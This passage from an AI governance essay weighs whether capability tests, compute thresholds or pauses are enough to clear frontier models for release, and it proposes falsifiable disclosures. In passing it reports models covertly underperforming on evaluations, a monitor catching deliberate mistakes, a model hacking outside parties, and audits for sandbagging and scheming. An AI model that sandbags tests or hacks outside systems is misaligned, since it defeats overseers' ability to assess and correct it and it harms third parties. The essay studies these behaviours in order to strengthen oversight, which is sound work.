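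An example with invented numbers shows why it may be best to use both tests and a threshold based on computing power. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the tests catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The developers then guard 17 models and miss 2 dangerous ones. Suppose that the threshold covers 60 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, so it misses 1. If either trigger is enough, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the developers guard about 65 models and miss 0.2 dangerous ones on average. That is a tenth as many misses as with tests alone, but it requires safeguards on 48 more models. The tradeoff seems worthwhile where safeguards are a fairly small burden, as Anthropic found with ASL-3, and much less clearly so where they block a great deal of legitimate use.

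The second policy is to require positive evidence of safety before release, as Miotti and Wasil proposed. This would be a stricter use of capability evaluations, which would still supply some of the evidence. Its main weakness is that developers may be unable to meet the standard. Kaur calculates that no feasible number of clean prompts is good evidence about the rarest harms. Unless developers had other evidence, a strict rule would forbid any model suspected of such a harm, including many harmless ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how bad the harm would be.

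The third policy is not to proceed. Dung and Mai observe that AI systems from 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, but that "let's only build 2010-level AI" is not a workable proposal, because better systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. Both arguments concern what other developers would do, and neither is evidence that any particular model is safe. Not building a model is the only policy that can't fail because a test missed something, but it gives up the model's benefits, including those for defenders against cyberattacks. Short pauses are clearly workable, since OpenAI paused for 11 days and Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks.

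Tests combined with a compute trigger look better than tests alone wherever the safeguards are affordable. The case for demanding positive evidence, or for stopping, is strongest for harms that are catastrophic and too rare to test for. The position can therefore be kept as part of a better policy, but its defenders can't settle the argument by saying that it's only a policy.

### A modest claim and a stronger one

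A developer could defend the insufficiency claim when pressed by critics and rely on the adequacy claim when it wants to release a model. Vishwarupe and colleagues' distinction between descriptive and normative claims helps to detect this. A descriptive claim reports a result, such as a benchmark score, while a normative claim concludes that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. They argue that normative claims have greater consequences but usually come with less evidence that outsiders can check.

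The system card for GPT-6 Astra makes both descriptive and normative claims. Its report that Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, against a threshold of 0.600, is descriptive. OpenAI concluded from tests that included low scores that Astra did not need a Critical rating in biology. This conclusion is normative, and it assumes that Astra was trying to do well on the tests. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it would probably fail to catch the model covertly underperforming.

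Here OpenAI made the modest and the strong claim together without being pressed, so this is not a retreat under criticism. Anthropic's letter to Congress is closer to a retreat, because the company made a strong claim about why Claude had hacked outside parties and later retreated from it. But the letter concerned the model's goals rather than its capabilities, and it didn't argue for releasing anything. These examples support a milder charge than bad faith, which is that a developer may publish both a serious doubt about its tests and a conclusion based on them without explaining why the conclusion still holds.

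Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that each claim be only as strong as the evidence others can examine. If a developer can't show its evidence even to confidential reviewers, it may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. They wrote this rule for conference papers, but it would suit system cards too. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered most for safety, and Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk report.

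### What would make the position testable

Developers could expose the adequacy claim to refutation before a catastrophe by publishing four things. Some of them already publish something close.

| What to publish | Closest published example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A result, named beforehand, that would stop a release | OpenAI's indicative thresholds, which can lead to a higher rating | A result that would keep a finished model from release |
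| Detection rates on positive controls | OpenAI's figure for how many of Astra's deliberate mistakes its monitor caught | The same figure for the capability tests themselves |
| How often safeguards fail together | Outside researchers' measurements, such as Yang's | A rate for a developer's own safeguards |
| A date or capability level at which the argument lapses | METR's warning that its time horizons were unreliable above 16 hours | A rule that a model loses its clearance at that point |

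Naming the result beforehand matters because people can always find a reason afterwards why a bad result was tolerable. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, which, after disasters such as thalidomide, began to require trials with enough patients and a plan registered in advance. An AI laboratory would similarly register the harm it is testing for, the rate it could detect and the rule for deciding. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a falsifiable comparison needs an independent outcome to compare with the test. For Astra's biology rating, OpenAI could have named a laboratory trial as that outcome, fixed its elicitation method, and stated which result would show that the computer tests were misleading.

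Most developers still fall short of this. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were. Google DeepMind did better with its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the company for releasing its tests and for being unusually open about its reasoning and some of the ways it could be wrong.

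Laboratories seldom report detection rates on positive controls, and these rates may be embarrassingly low. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers trying to identify which models were hiding their abilities were wrong about most of them. But a published rate of 30% is far more useful than an unpublished one, because outsiders can then discount a clean result by the right amount.

Refuting a claim that safeguards rarely fail together takes less work than supporting it. Suppose a developer says that its three safeguards fail together in only 1 attack in 1,000, as they would if each failed independently 10% of the time. To support this with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 independent attacks with none getting through. But if a shared weakness makes the safeguards fail together 2.1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least two of 225 attacks would get through. If the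 developer were right, that chance would be only about 2%. A few hundred good attacks could therefore expose a serious error, and OpenAI's new outside evaluators could plausibly run that many.

Interpreting the failures would be harder. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested several safeguards on small open models. They found that much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures came from some requests being easier to get through, but they couldn't attribute the rest to particular pairs of safeguards. The total overlap may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the whole set is adequate.

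Any such measurement will also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so safeguards built from AI models may become less independent over time. Capability test scores also go out of date, because users find better ways to elicit what a model can do. Suppose a model scores 45 on a test where 60 marks danger, and better methods add three points a month. Its clearance should then lapse after five months unless somebody tests it again. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, are similar to this, but a new report does not automatically withdraw the old conclusion. Under OpenAI's policy, distilled and fine-tuned models ordinarily inherit the original model's clearance, so the clearance can outlast the original model.
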